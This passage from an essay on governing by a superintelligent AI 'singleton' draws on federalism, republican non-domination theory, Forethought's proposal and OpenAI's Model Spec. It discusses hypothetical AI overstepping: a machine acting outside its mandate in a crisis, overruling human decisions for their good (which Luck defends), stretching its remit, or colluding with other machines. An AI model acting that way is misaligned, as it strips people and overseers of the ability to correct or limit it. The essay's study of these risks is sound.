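Legislatures might give the machine more work after seeing how well it did the first task. Each transfer would be democratic, but together they could leave the lower levels with little to do. The remedy is a rigid constitution that makes such transfers difficult. It can work even if nobody understands the machine, but it would also block transfers that would save lives. If all the legislatures wanted to delegate, they could presumably amend the constitution.

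A crisis might lead the machine to act outside its mandate. It would probably succeed, so people would be inclined to approve its actions afterwards. Rost proposes writing rules for crises in advance, though these would face the usual difficulty of deciding when an emergency is over.

The boundaries between fields are also vague. A machine that can trace how schooling affects health, and how health affects security, will keep finding reasons to coordinate all three. The remedy here is an independent body that rules on boundaries, but its members would have to assess the machine's claims about how the fields are connected. If they couldn't, this check would fail along with the others. By Rost's own argument, then, the claim that better institutions could solve the problem looks optimistic.

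### Whether the tests were bound to fail the machine

An obvious objection is that Rost's tests guaranteed his result. They come from democratic theories that expect people to understand and contest their rulers' decisions, and he applied them to a ruler he had defined as beyond human understanding.

Rost gives two answers. First, existing institutions had mixed results on the tests, so not everything fails them. Second, he states the tests' democratic assumptions so that readers can ask whether each failure shows a problem with the machine or a gap in the theory.

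The first answer is irrelevant, because a test that is fair to central banks can still be impossible for this machine to pass. The machine fails on legitimacy and non-domination almost by definition. It fails on resilience largely because of the decision to study one machine, and Rost accepts that several might do better. Only the failure on subsidiarity depends on a prediction that could prove false. That prediction concerns what legislatures and the machine would do over time, and it fits the history of federations fairly well.

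The second answer is stronger. Someone who cares only about results can accept all of Rost's analysis and still conclude that people don't need to understand their rulers. The paper cannot refute that view, but it shows what its supporters would give up.

### Pettit on power that nobody uses

The non-domination test comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived the ancient Roman idea that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's choices, even if it never does. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but allows such speech at election time. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. In Pettit's view, people are protected enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for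 fear or deference.

Some philosophers think this standard is impossible to meet. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Similarly, in a federation, a province that can hold off the center can also mistreat its own minorities. Niko Kolodny adds that other people could always band together against you, which would mean that everyone is always dominated.

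Pettit replies that an existing agent with power over you is different from the possibility that such an agent will form, so strangers who have not organized don't yet dominate anyone. This reply doesn't apply to a machine singleton, which is already an agent with such power. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes the remedy for domination as "antipower", which is some power that people hold in return over those who govern them. Nobody would have such power over a machine able to defeat every challenge.

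Sparrow (2023) concludes in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people living under even a friendly superintelligence would be its pets. They would have good reason to keep trying to please it, and he thinks this is a strong reason not to build one.

### Dahl on guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by guardians, a small group supposed to know best. As Rost summarizes the argument, guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and no group has ever shown that it had enough. A superintelligent machine might be the first ruler with enough knowledge, but its virtue would depend on whether its makers had solved the alignment problem.

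If the machine had both, a critic of guardians would need an argument that doesn't depend on human failings. The best candidate is that knowing more does not give anyone the right to decide. A doctor may know which operation is most likely to succeed, but the patient decides whether to have it. Suppose a town could gain two years of life expectancy by giving up a fishing tradition. The machine could calculate the gain exactly, but more knowledge would not settle how much the tradition should matter to the town's people.

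### A limit the machine cannot want to break

One reply to Pettit and Dahl is that they were thinking of human rulers, who can change their minds. A king who promises to leave a province alone may regret it when he needs money. A machine that could never want to break its limit would not be making a promise, and perhaps it would not have the power to interfere at will. Pettit's own theory lends this some support, because he thinks an agent that doesn't know it has the means to interfere does not yet have the power to do so. An agent that can't form the intention to interfere seems similar.

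Sparrow replies that a machine that simply never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made that desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, or that the result would count as an agent. Luck (2024) answers the second doubt well in *Freedom, AI and God*, arguing that most people could not form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

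Luck does not want an unbreakable limit. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to attack any alien civilization that might become a threat. A machine that could overrule this decision would be better than one that could not. He would therefore accept a machine that gave people as much freedom as possible but stepped in whenever that was right, as good parents do with children.

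This is a reasonable defense of a friendly machine, but it removes the limit on the machine's power. A province would control its schools only for as long as the machine thought it should. French lords' right to mint coins depended on the king in the same way, and Francis I cancelled it.

A fixed limit would be more secure than a promise, but the machine would still have to interpret it. Many of the judges who enlarged federal power believed they were applying the constitution. A machine trying to follow its rules could likewise conclude that a curriculum was a security matter.

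Making the limit permanent also makes any mistakes in it permanent, as Sparrow warns. Founders could allow corrections, but whoever controlled the corrections could remove the limit. A partial solution is to make the machine's powers easier to reduce than to extend. For example, half the units might be able to remove a power, while adding one would require nine tenths. This would work only if the machine accepted votes it could ignore, and the world might be slow to give it a power it urgently needed.

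### Several machines that check one another

Some proposals avoid relying on one machine's aims. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that governments use AI systems built around values such as transparency and due process. These would check, and be checked by, the AI systems of companies and other branches of government. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls for a "Madisonian architecture" that divides power among AI, people, states and businesses.

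Both proposals borrow the idea that rival powers restrain one another. They also do better than a singleton by Pettit's standard, because machines that have not joined forces are only a possible dominator, as long as none is strong enough to dominate people alone.

Madison's branches of government had separate officials with ambitions of their own, and most ultimately answered to voters. Machines trained in similar ways, by contrast, might share the same faults or easily reach agreements with one another. A balance among the strong also does not necessarily protect the weak. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland.

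If the machines could still fight one another, the world would have no singleton and would be exposed to the arms races a singleton is supposed to prevent. If a common set of rules reliably stopped them from fighting, whoever controlled those rules would be the top authority.

### Protected states

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence, which could leave the United States able to dominate every other country. It proposes that "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea keep as much bargaining power as they can, for example by being ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. They would use that power to demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

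The plan resembles Riker's account of how federations begin, since the weaker side bargains while the stronger side still needs its cooperation. After that, the member units rely on a limit in the machine's goals instead of their own power to resist.

Forethought acknowledges that the limit would bind only if the United States could not attack even after retraining the machine, switching it off, building a stronger one or bombing its data centers. The country would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might well consider insane. Other countries would also struggle to verify the arrangement. Besides inspecting the machine's training, they would need to know that no combination of people and other machines could overpower it, which Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

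The plan gives the protected countries no vote at the center and no court to decide what counts as interference. The United States could still become vastly richer than these countries and offer them money with conditions attached, as the federal government does with American states. The plan also doesn't protect minorities inside the countries. Forethought acknowledges that having many powers makes war and reckless competition more likely, but it values the chance to try different political systems and avoid a single point of failure.

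### Developers' published principles

Some AI companies already publish rules for their machines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no instruction to the model can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, and then instructions from users. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, and the document "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the levels below.

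This closely resembles a constitution that lists a few central powers and leaves the rest to the units, and the reasoning is similar. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few" and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he proposes wide access to AI rather than many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider. Unlike the units of a federation, customers have no powers of their own, only a service that the provider can change.

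OpenAI can also rewrite its principles. Euronews (2026) compared the new principles with an earlier charter, which said the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The new principles don't repeat that phrase. Altman promises to be open about future changes, but he can imagine periods when the company would have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, which works like an emergency clause with no time limit and no vote.

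OpenAI did not write these documents as a charter for a world authority, and it is more open in them than a private company has to be. As a template for such a charter, they lack an independent judge and any requirement that the people living under the rules consent to changes. The *Model Spec* also acknowledges that OpenAI's AI models do not yet fully follow it.
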